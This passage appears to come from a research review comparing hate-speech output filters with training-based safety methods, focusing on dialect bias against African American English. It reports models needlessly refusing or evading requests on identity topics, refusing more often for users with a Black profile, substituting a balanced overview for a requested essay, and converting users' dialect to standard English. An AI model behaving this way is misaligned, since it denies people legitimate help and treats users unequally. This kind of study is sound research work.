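The two human annotators, both members of the research team, found so few differences that chance could easily explain them. Language models' judgements of moderation produced the larger gaps and agreed only slightly with the humans' judgements. A separate classifier that labelled each response individually detected more moderation on ChatGPT's website than in its API, but the reverse for Gemini.

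The results are weak evidence about filters in particular, because "moderated" included warnings and evasive answers as well as outright refusals. Gemini's API responses were 34 percent longer than those on its website, while ChatGPT's website responses were about twice as long as those from its API. Lipphardt and colleagues take these differences as a sign of different generation settings, not just a filter applied afterwards.

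GPT-4o's judgments showed no difference between Gemini's website and its API for hate speech. The study used only statements chosen to be sensitive, with no harmless set for comparison, so it can't measure how often filters block text wrongly. In the clearest case of blocking it reports, the researchers tried to use Gemini as a third judge, and its API rejected every request to assess moderation on safety grounds.

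### Therapy transcripts

In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 258 transcripts of human counselling through three filters to find out whether moderation would stop a chatbot from discussing painful subjects. No chatbot took part in the conversations, so every flag came from a filter and not from a model's refusal.

OpenAI's moderation model flagged 2 percent of the material and ShieldGemma flagged 1 percent. Llama Guard 3 flagged 28 percent, but about 90 percent of its flags were for "Specialized Advice", a category that covers medical, legal and financial guidance. Counsellors routinely give advice. Turning that category off would reduce the share flagged to roughly 3 percent, and a developer who blocked only hate would see few of these flags.

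The filters' main failing was missing harmful replies from counsellors, with miss rates of 91 percent for OpenAI, 97 percent for ShieldGemma and 66 percent for Llama Guard. These figures cover all kinds of harm, and much bad counselling is dismissive or reckless rather than hateful, so part of the task was one that the developers hadn't designed the filters for.

Kim, Wang and colleagues also trained a small Mistral model on examples of good and bad counselling. It caught 51 percent of the harmful replies, more than any of the three filters. But its published scores imply that it also wrongly flagged about 35 percent of the harmless ones, compared with about 3 percent for OpenAI's model, so a chatbot using it would interrupt roughly a third of its acceptable replies.

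## The same classifier at the output and in training, compared

A developer can use a toxicity classifier during training instead of at the output, for example to remove toxic documents from the training data so that the model writes less toxic text. Two teams compared the two approaches in 2021, one using GPT-2 and the other a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Both models are very small by current standards, and neither had a modern chatbot's safety training. The teams measured toxicity, which is broader than hate speech.

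### Four methods on GPT-2

Xu and colleagues used toxicity labels from Civil Comments in four ways. The simplest was to train GPT-2 further on the non-toxic comments. Two other methods, PPLM and GeDi, steered GPT-2 as it generated text. PPLM trains a classifier on GPT-2's internal activations and uses it to push them away from toxicity. GeDi combines GPT-2's predictions with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text. The fourth method was an output filter, which generated ten drafts with GPT-2 and kept the one that PPLM's classifier scored as least toxic.

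The team measured the damage to GPT-2 with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups such as gay people or Muslims. These increases add about 0.74 and 1.46 to the loss per token, so the loss rose about twice as much on the tweets that mentioned minorities. Perplexity also rose disproportionately on tweets in African American English (AAE).

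Some of the increase probably came from testing on tweets after training on comments. But the team used Perspective to select the harmless tweets, so the test probably left out many harmless tweets that a biased classifier would score highly, and the true gap may be larger.

Stronger steering widened the perplexity gap between AAE and White-aligned English. GPT-2's perplexity was originally about three times as high on AAE. With GeDi at the strongest setting shown, it was almost 400 times as high.

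Xu and colleagues did not report perplexity for the output filter, because filtering finished drafts leaves GPT-2's own predictions unchanged. These figures therefore can't show that output filtering is less biased. Even measuring the loss of the model and filter together could miss a bias, as the bound by Welbl and colleagues shows.

The human ratings do cover all four methods. Crowdworkers read the first half of a tweet and two continuations, one by the original GPT-2 and one by a detoxified version, and chose the better one. All four methods reduced toxicity, and all except further training on non-toxic comments made the text less fluent. Quality was consistently lower after AAE prompts, especially in staying on topic. For example, when given the start of an AAE tweet about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, GeDi produced "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

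Each dialect had only 50 prompts, and crowdworkers who didn't know AAE may have misjudged some continuations. Still, the output filter and PPLM used the same classifier, and the text after AAE prompts got worse with both.

### Filtered training data or several drafts

Welbl and colleagues tested data filtering more directly. They trained one model on C4, a large collection of web pages, and three more from scratch, each on a filtered version of C4. The filtered versions left out every document with a Perspective toxicity score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The output filter used a different classifier, trained on Civil Comments. The model trained on unfiltered C4 generated up to four drafts, stopping at the first that scored below 0.01. If none did, the filter kept the lowest-scoring one.

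To measure toxicity, the team had each version continue 100,000 prompts, 25 times per prompt. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations had a Perspective score above 0.5. The short continuations were 20 tokens long and the long ones up to 100.

| Method | Documents kept | Toxic prompts, short | Non-toxic prompts, short | Toxic prompts, long | Non-toxic prompts, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
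| None | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| Data filter, 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Data filter, 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Data filter, 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Output filter | 100% | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Output filter and data filter, 0.05 | 22% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

On short continuations, the output filter reduced measured toxicity more than the strictest data filter did, even though Perspective had also selected the training data, which should have favoured the data filters. On long continuations, the strictest data filter did better after toxic prompts, while the output filter remained slightly better after non-toxic ones. The long test is probably more reliable, since cutting a text off after 20 tokens can leave a fragment such as "ass" that triggers the classifier. Combining the two methods worked best in both tests.

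Human raters also found the detoxified versions less toxic, so the improvement was real. Unlike the crowdworkers who rated GPT-2, they saw almost no loss of quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average ratings changed by at most 0.01 for comprehensibility and grammar, and by at most 0.04 for consistency with the prompt. But this comparison used general web prompts, so it doesn't contradict the finding about AAE.

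### Losses on text by and about minorities

Data filtering made the model worse at predicting text in general. With the strictest filter, its loss was about the same as that of an unfiltered model less than a third its size. Loss rose by 0.17 (7 percent) on the least toxic web documents and by 0.9 (34 percent) on the most toxic. A developer would want a larger increase on toxic text, but the increase was also uneven across harmless text.

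The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. After data filtering, the loss was higher for the women. Among ethnic groups, the original model did best on text about Hispanic Americans, but filtering raised the loss most for that group. So a filter can create a bias the original model did not have. The original model already had a higher loss on AAE tweets (5.53) than on White-aligned ones (4.77), and filtering widened that gap.

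These results may overstate the effect of a typical data filter. Platforms that moderate comments usually flag text with a Perspective score above 0.7 to 0.9. The thresholds here were far lower. The strictest removed 78 percent of the documents, and Perspective rated most of those as probably harmless. Welbl and colleagues point out that Jigsaw's work on reducing bias focused on higher scores. The smaller amount of training data may also explain part of the rise in loss, but it doesn't obviously explain why the rise was larger for some groups.

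Strict data filtering also weakened the model's ability to recognise toxicity. A simple classifier trained on each model's internal activations had an F1 of 0.78 for the original model and 0.73 for the one with the strictest data filter.

### High scores after detoxification

After strong detoxification, human raters judged most of the continuations with high Perspective scores to be harmless. Once truly toxic text is rare, false positives make up most of what scores highly, which also explains an output filter's wrong blocks.

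Among continuations that scored above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1 percent of those from the original model and 30.2 percent of those from the model with the strictest data filter. One of the researchers checked 50 continuations and judged 32 percent false positives, 34 percent toxic and 34 percent unclear. A developer who kept tightening the filter to lower this score would probably remove more of the harmless text about gay people.

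Other false positives had nothing to do with any group. The team published seven high-scoring texts, including a beer review and a music lesson, from a model with both filters. Five of them contain a word such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", whose first four letters spell a slur against Hispanic people. Those letters may have raised the Perspective scores.

Perspective's scores also showed a gap between dialects that human raters did not find. Perspective scored at least one of the original model's 25 continuations per prompt as toxic for 72 percent of AAE prompts and 59 percent of White-aligned ones. With the strictest data filter, the figures were 22 and 14 percent. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters gave the original model's continuations an average toxicity of 0.11 after AAE prompts and 0.10 after White-aligned ones. For the filtered model, the averages were 0.02 and 0.04. The raters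 scored only 100 continuations in each condition, so they could have missed a modest difference.

### How the bias moves into the model

A thought experiment by Welbl and colleagues shows why a biased classifier should have much the same effect at the output as in training. Suppose a model writes every kind of text exactly as often as it occurs in the training data. A developer filters the model's output and trains a second model on the texts that pass. This amounts to filtering the original training data, because the first model's output has the same mix of texts. If the filter removes 20 percent of harmless AAE texts and 5 percent of other harmless texts, the second model will learn to write less AAE than the first, even with no filter on its own output.

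Real training isn't this exact, and it can strengthen or weaken a bias in the data. Neither experiment fully tests the argument, because Welbl and colleagues used different classifiers for the data and the output, and Xu and colleagues did not filter the original training data. But both found that a classifier's bias can affect what the model writes, so moving a biased classifier from the output into training doesn't remove the problem.

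The effect of filtering training data is also harder to reverse. A developer can change an output filter's threshold in minutes and rescore texts that it blocked. To try a different data filter, Welbl and colleagues had to train a new model, which took about five days on 128 cores of Google's specialised AI chips.

Outsiders may not know that a developer filtered the training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier (*What Are They Filtering Out?*, 2025) surveyed 55 papers and technical reports on language models and datasets, and found that developers had become less open about how they remove harmful text from training data. The reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, among others, did not mention any such filtering. However, the filtering of an open dataset can be easier to study than a commercial output filter. C4 is available with and without its main word filter, so anyone can count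 what was removed.

A tester usually can't tell which stage of training makes a finished model treat groups differently. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two recent open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, 2,219 prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. Telling the models that the user was Black raised the refusal rate, while writing the instruction in African American English reduced refusals to almost zero. The researchers ran the models locally, so the refusals probably came from the models rather than a provider's output filter.

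This pattern is the opposite of what a classifier biased against AAE would produce. It may come from safety training that teaches models to be careful when a user states a race. But the study used only one AAE instruction, which the researchers wrote with help from a language model, so the result may depend on its wording.

### AAE in pretraining data

Companies train their models on more text than people could check, so they use automatic filters to select it. C4's creators removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), this removed 42 percent of the documents in African American English (AAE) and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned English. AAE made up 0.07 percent of the documents that remained. Welbl and colleagues trained on this version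 of C4, so even their "unfiltered" model had learned from filtered text.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of AAE documents in 12 open datasets. In those meant for general training, it ranged from 0.007 to 0.18 percent. The paper's counts for C4 imply that the word list removed about 37 percent of the AAE documents, close to the earlier figure.

Both studies identified AAE with the same statistical model, which was built from tweets and works poorly on web pages. Deas and colleagues had three AAE speakers check 1,054 documents from C4. The speakers found identifiable AAE in only 45 percent of the documents to which the model assigned a 50 to 60 percent probability of being AAE, and in only 23 percent of those to which it assigned a probability above 90 percent. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true share of AAE is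 therefore probably even lower than reported, and the share of real AAE that the word list removed is uncertain.

The team also ran 16 newer filters on web pages that the model had labelled as AAE or White-aligned English with a probability of at least 80 percent. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAE pages lower scores on average, which makes a developer more likely to remove those pages. The only toxicity classifier of the 16 was among these 13, but most of the other filters judged quality or detected the language. Some of the pages labelled as AAE were probably spam, which a quality filter should remove.

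More AAE in the training data would not necessarily make a model write better AAE. The three annotators thought 51 percent of the C4 documents in which they found AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were company advertisements imitating AAE. The annotators also considered about 29 percent of the AAE texts that had passed the word list inappropriate for a language model to write, though they often disagreed about which ones. A developer who simply removed the filter would add more slurs and stereotypes along with the ordinary AAE.

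The toxicity classifier that Deas and colleagues tested comes from Dolma, an open dataset of three trillion tokens. *Dolma* (2024) checks the classifier for dialect bias by comparing how often it flagged comments from different countries, using country as a rough substitute for dialect. This check can't detect bias against AAE because it treats all commenters in the United States as one group.

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on web pages and compared removals by who was mentioned rather than by dialect. Each of their five samples contained about 128,000 mentions of named people. Dolma's classifier removed 0.9 percent of the mentions of Western women and 0.3 percent of those of Western men. C4's word list removed 4.2 and 2.3 percent.

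Part of this gap comes from the removal of pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women removed. With a threshold of 0.8, Perspective removed 0.13 percent of mentions of Western women and 0.11 percent of mentions of Western men. This tiny gap suggests that much of the bias found in the 2021 experiment may have come from its thresholds of 0.2 and below.

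### Keeping some toxic text

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) confirmed in a larger experiment that data filtering makes models worse at recognising toxicity. It compared models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on differently filtered versions of the same datasets. The most heavily filtered models generated the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity, even after further training on that task. Models trained on data with some of the least toxic documents removed were the best at identifying it. This held on all the test sets, including the implicit hate in ToxiGen.

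This comparison is missing from the work of de Kock and colleagues, who suspected that removing toxic text from training data makes models worse at recognising it. The comparison also matters for output filters, because a guard model may miss more hate if the developer of its underlying language model filtered most hateful text out of the training data.

The filters also affected unrelated abilities. Removing the most toxic 39 percent of C4 lowered scores on question-answering tests by 2.7 percent on average. The amount of text removed can't fully explain the drop, because removing the least toxic 8 percent raised the scores by 1.7 percent.

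Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and deliberately added toxic text. They trained models with one billion parameters on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then shifted the models' internal activations to steer them away from toxicity. The table compares models trained without 4chan text to models trained with 10 percent. It shows their average toxicity on two sets of prompts, scored from 0 to 100 by Perspective, and their loss on ordinary web text.

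| 4chan text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| None | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| None | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

The 4chan text made the model more toxic without steering, but with weak steering the model that had seen 4chan was the less toxic of the two, at almost the same loss. This advantage was less consistent with stronger steering. In the last two rows, where the losses are again similar, the 4chan model did much better on ToxiGen and slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. Toxicity after steering rose again when the share of 4chan text went above 10 percent.

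Li and colleagues attribute the benefit to how the model represents toxicity. A model stores many concepts as directions in its activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap, and pushing the model away from one concept also pushes it away from those that overlap with it. In a toy model, the direction for a rare kind of text overlapped less with others when the training data contained more of that text. A model trained on enough toxic text may therefore have a more distinct direction for toxicity, which a developer can suppress with less damage to other concepts.

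If so, keeping some toxic text might also protect harmless text about minorities, because a clearer concept of toxicity should overlap less with group names. Li and colleagues did not test this, or any effect on AAE. They scored toxicity with Perspective, and the ToxiGen prompts are about minorities, so steering could lower the scores partly by making the model stop mentioning minorities.

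## Training the model's own judgement instead of filtering

Filtering training data with a classifier still depends on a toxicity score, but developers can also shape what a model writes without one. They can train it on people's comparisons of answers, train it to reason over a written policy, or reward it for helping as much as that policy allows.

An output filter can only act on finished text, while a model trained to use its own judgement can plan its answer. When a student asks for the history of an anti-gay slur, the model can quote the word once and explain who used it and why. It can also use context from the whole conversation, such as the fact that the user is writing a novel or answering a bigoted relative. Some guard models read the conversation too, but they can only pass or flag an answer that another model wrote.

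### Preference training

In preference training, raters, often crowdworkers, compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers to a given prompt. The chatbot then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A shorter method, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model.

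Raters usually judge helpfulness as well as safety, so a chatbot that refuses to explain a slur should lose reward. A hate-speech filter has no similar penalty for blocking a useful answer, because its score doesn't measure helpfulness.

But raters can mark down dialect for the same reasons that labellers mistake it for abuse, and training can magnify a small bias in the reward. In the usual form of RLHF, the developer balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let p(y) be the original model's probability of writing answer y to a given prompt, r(y) the reward for that answer, and β the strength of the penalty. The best possible result of training is a model that writes y with probability

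q(y) = p(y) e^(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two replies say the same thing, one in African American English (AAE) and one in standard English, and the original model is equally likely to write either. If the reward model scores the AAE reply 0.2 lower and β is 0.1, the odds of AAE fall by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Of these two replies, the trained model would then write the AAE one only about 12 percent of the time. Real training usually stops short of this result, so the shift would be smaller. An output filter with the same bias of 0.2 in its score would affect only replies close to its threshold.

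### Reward models and African American English

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models for this kind of bias. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test set, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rules to rewrite the prompts and answers in AAE. The reward models chose the better answer less often in AAE, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

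Like filters, the models made errors in both directions. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly scored a refusal higher in standard English, but in AAE it favoured an answer that supplied a PIN. Another model favoured a supportive answer to someone asking where to have a sick dog put down, but favoured a refusal when the answers were in AAE.

All 17 models also gave standard English answers higher scores than machine-made AAE versions of the same answers. This result did not hold for text written by people. On 2,365 matched pairs, mostly tweets, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no significant difference. However, those pairs lacked the prompts that reward models are normally given. AAE-speaking students had also rated the naturalness of machine-made text from one of the two rule sets at only 3 out of 5, so the lower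 scores for that AAE may reflect odd spelling as well as dialect.

Mire and colleagues also compared an AAE reply with a standard English reply to the same AAE prompt. Every model scored the standard English reply higher, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85 (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). A chatbot trained on such rewards would learn to answer AAE speakers in standard English. This may suit formal tasks, for which many of the Black Americans whom Sandoval and colleagues surveyed preferred standard English, but it is a mistake when a novelist asks for dialogue in AAE.

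*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found a less consistent pattern in ten reward models. Yang gave the models reasoning problems in standard English and AAE, with the same correct answer after both versions of a problem. Eight of the ten models scored the two versions differently on average, but the direction depended on the kind of problem. Across the models, scores were higher for standard English on algorithm problems and for AAE on logic and planning problems. All the differences were small.

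Yang's result doesn't contradict the finding about replies, because Yang changed the dialect of the prompt and kept the reply the same. Training mostly compares different replies to the same prompt, so a reward model that scored every reply to an AAE prompt slightly lower would have little effect on what the chatbot learns. The finding about replies comes from a comparison closer to the one made in training.

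*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found the same preference for standard English in six finished chatbot models, but couldn't determine whether reward models caused it. Grammar such as the double negative in "ain't nobody" triggered the preference most strongly. The researchers reduced the preference without retraining by shifting the activations in four layers of each model towards those typical of AAE text. This improved the match between the user's dialect and the model's continuation about twice as much as the best alternative they tried.

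### Prejudice that remains after preference training

Preference training can change what a model says about a group without changing how it judges people who write like members of that group. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues showed this in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They gave 12 language models tweets in African American English or standard English and asked, without mentioning race, what kind of person would say such a thing.

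GPT-3.5 most strongly associated speakers of African American English (AAE) with words such as "lazy" and "aggressive". When the prompt named African Americans directly, its top words included "brilliant" and "passionate". In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was the defendant's words, the models convicted 68.7 percent of the time when those words were in AAE and 62.1 percent when they were in standard English.

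Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, its predecessor trained without human feedback, to find out what that feedback had changed. They rated the top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). For African Americans named as a group, the average rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For speakers of African American English, it did not change significantly (−1.15 to −1.03).

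Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to conceal racism. Their figures also fit a simpler explanation: the training improved the statements raters could check and had no effect on the rest. The gap between the models' open statements and their judgements about dialect widened because the statements improved, while the judgements stayed about as negative as before. The comparison also covers only two old models, which may have differed in more than human feedback.

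Newer models show similar associations, though the effects are modest. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten open models 260 sentences in four varieties of English and measured how likely each model was to apply various adjectives to the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Compared with standard American English, AAE raised the probability of negative adjectives by roughly 17 percent on average, and Nigerian Pidgin raised it by roughly 13 percent. Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige, lowered it.

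Some of this may be noise. When Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect sentences with trivial facts, such as whether the person liked red or blue, the scores still moved, and the shifts for dialect were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large. Scores for some opposite traits also rose together. For example, AAE raised a roommate's scores for both "dirty" and "clean". The study did not compare the models before and after preference training.

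How a developer collects preferences may also affect dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap in ratings between AAE and standard English was larger when the models rated both tweets together than when they rated each alone. Preference training relies on side-by-side comparisons, so a developer who replaces human raters with a language model could build in more bias than a test on single texts would show.

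Kondapally and colleagues then trained a small Llama model to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the standard English version. This narrowed the gap for some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent when it rated them side by side.

None of these studies counted wrongly refused or blocked answers, but they suggest that a chatbot can avoid racist statements and still judge a harmless message more harshly because of the dialect it is written in. This bias could affect any safety method that relies on the model to judge a user's intent.

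### Training on a written policy

In preference training, the rules exist only in the raters' choices. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models, the developer trains the model to reason about a written policy before it answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, outline the steps:

1. The developer assigns each training prompt to a safety category, which has a written specification of safe and unsafe answers.
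2. A reasoning model receives the prompt together with the specification and an instruction to consult it. It writes out its reasoning and then an answer.
3. A second model, which also has the specification, judges the answers, and the developer discards the unsafe ones.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on the original prompt, the reasoning and the answer, but leaves out the specification. The chatbot therefore has to learn the policy well enough to apply it from memory.
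5. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the chatbot earns rewards for following the policy.

A policy can allow quoting a slur to explain it but prohibit using it to insult someone. The model can then apply that distinction to the user's request. Developers can often edit a guard model's policy in the prompt, but this policy is part of the trained model.

A model can misapply a good policy. Llama Guard 3 flagged friendly uses of slurs that its written definition of hate would have allowed, and a chatbot could make the same kind of mistake. The training examples also depend on the model that writes them. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a variant in which a stronger model writes the reasoning used to train a weaker one, and reports that larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers. If the teacher mistakes a reclaimed slur for an insult, the student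 will probably learn that mistake too.

### Safe completions

Older safety training taught a model either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the prompt suggested about the user's intent, so small changes in wording could reverse the decision. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI report that o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge but refused a blunter request for the same information.

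Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead. The model learns to choose between answering directly, giving general help that leaves out the harmful part, and refusing with an explanation and an alternative. In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores the answer's safety (s) and another its helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

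An unsafe answer receives no reward, however helpful it is. A safe refusal receives little reward if it is useless, but can receive a high reward if it offers a good alternative, which counts as indirect help.

The safety score comes from a classifier, so a biased classifier can still train the model to make wrong judgements. The table gives invented scores for three answers to the student's question about the slur. The fair classifier scores the full explanation as safe, while the biased one scores it lower because it contains the slur.

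| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety, fair grader | Reward | Safety, biased grader | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation that quotes the slur | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| General explanation without the word | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A model trained with the biased grader would learn to leave the word out. The student would get a vaguer answer, and the developer would have no blocked text to examine.

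OpenAI tested the method by training two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. On about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT use, the safe-completion model was safer when a request could serve either a good or a bad purpose, and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests. Its safe answers were also more helpful. The test included hate speech but is weak evidence about it in particular, because more than half the prompts concerned crime and other wrongdoing, and the main comparison groups prompts by the user's intent.

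The method may also suit hate speech less well. A model can make an answer about explosives safe by leaving out quantities and procedures. But the harm in hate speech usually comes from what it says about a group, so a less detailed version may be just as hateful.

Contested but lawful opinions are a harder case. If a user asks for an essay in favour of much lower immigration, a cautious model could write a balanced overview of the debate instead. A grader might score the overview as safe and fairly helpful, and it would not be counted in a test that measures refusals, but the user would not have received the essay they asked for.

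Some research on constructive answers tries to improve refusals without reducing their number. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's existing decision about when to refuse and adds explanations and alternatives to the refusal. If the model wrongly refuses a request, the user would get a more useful reply, but still not the answer.

### Refusals on identity topics

Few studies have measured how often models wrongly refuse requests on identity topics. Dai and colleagues found low refusal rates for encyclopedic text, but they measured them across many social issues and in models released by 2025.

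Haq and Saldías found that telling a model the user was a Black man, rather than a white man, raised the probability of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points. All the refusals came from Gemma 3, since Qwen3-VL never refused.

Of the 1,743 responses that failed to do the task, 1,705 were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt, and only 38 were explicit refusals. The test prompts were unfinished sentences for the model to complete, so some of the evasions may have been misunderstandings rather than safety behaviour. But confusion about the task alone can't explain why the same prompts failed more often with a Black profile. Explicit refusals were most common for the white profile, which accounted for 15 of the 38.

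The study's apparent benefit from writing in AAE comes entirely from removing the user's profile. Gemma gave 630 evasive responses when the user had a Black profile and 116 when the instruction was in AAE with no profile, but a standard English instruction with no profile produced 95. Only Singaporean English produced fewer than standard English, with 16.

The effect of a stated identity matters because some chatbots store facts about their users and add them to later conversations. This context helps a model infer a user's purpose, but it also gives the model more ways to treat users differently. An output filter that checks only the answer can't make that error, because it has no information about who asked.

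### Filters and training compared

The table compares an output filter with the three kinds of training. Written-policy training and safe completions share a column because OpenAI built the second on the first.

| | Output filter | Preference training | Written policy and safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the error | The developer, from logs of blocked text; the user, if the product reports the block | The user, if the model refuses; a change of dialect or tone is easy to miss | The user, if the model refuses; the model's reasoning may show the developer which rule it applied |
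| How fast a developer can correct it | Minutes for a threshold, longer for the classifier | After new ratings and more training | After a policy change and more training |
| Whether it can differ by customer | Yes, through settings | Partly, through instructions in the prompt | Partly, through instructions in the prompt |
| Whether it survives release of the model's weights | No, each operator has to add a filter | Yes, unless someone trains it away | Yes, unless someone trains it away |
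| What happens when it fails | A harmless answer disappears or a hateful one gets through | The model refuses needlessly, drops the user's dialect or writes hate | The model refuses needlessly, gives a vaguer answer or writes hate |

A support forum for gay teenagers and a homework app for schools may reasonably want the same reclaimed slur treated differently. With a filter, each can choose its own threshold or policy. A trained model has the same default behaviour for every customer, and a customer's instructions may not fully override it.

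When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run the model with a different filter or none. François and colleagues see this control over safety tools as an advantage of open systems because it helps reduce the risks of unexpected model updates.

### A filter as a second layer

François and colleagues argue that safety depends on the whole system at least as much as on the model, which supports keeping a filter even when the model is well trained. Training can fail suddenly when a user finds a new jailbreak, but a developer can tighten a filter the same day. If a model wrote hate speech in one answer in 1,000 and a filter missed 10 percent of those answers, users would see hate speech in one answer in 10,000, provided the two failures were independent.

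The model's errors and the filter's errors probably aren't independent. A model that doesn't recognise a coded insult may repeat it in a summary, and a filter trained on similar text may miss it for the same reason. In general, a filter weaker than the model it checks can't reliably catch everything, because the model may be able to express harmful content in forms the filter can't interpret.

How much a filter helps also depends on the model's own judgement. In tests by Becker and colleagues, about two thirds of Mistral-7B's responses were hateful, and a filter that caught 90 percent of them would have cut that share to about 7 percent. GPT-5-nano wrote nothing hateful, so a filter could only have blocked harmless answers.

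A filter can also undo what the training achieved, as Azure's did when it flagged the rebuttal of the claim about Hindus. This conflict may become more common as models move from bare refusals to explanations, because an explanation has to mention the group and often the accusation.

Before letting a filter block answers, developers can run it in the background on real answers and have people check a sample of what it would have blocked, including answers in African American English (AAE) and answers about identity groups. If nearly all of those answers are harmless, developers can, without removing the filter, raise its threshold or use it only to alert reviewers.
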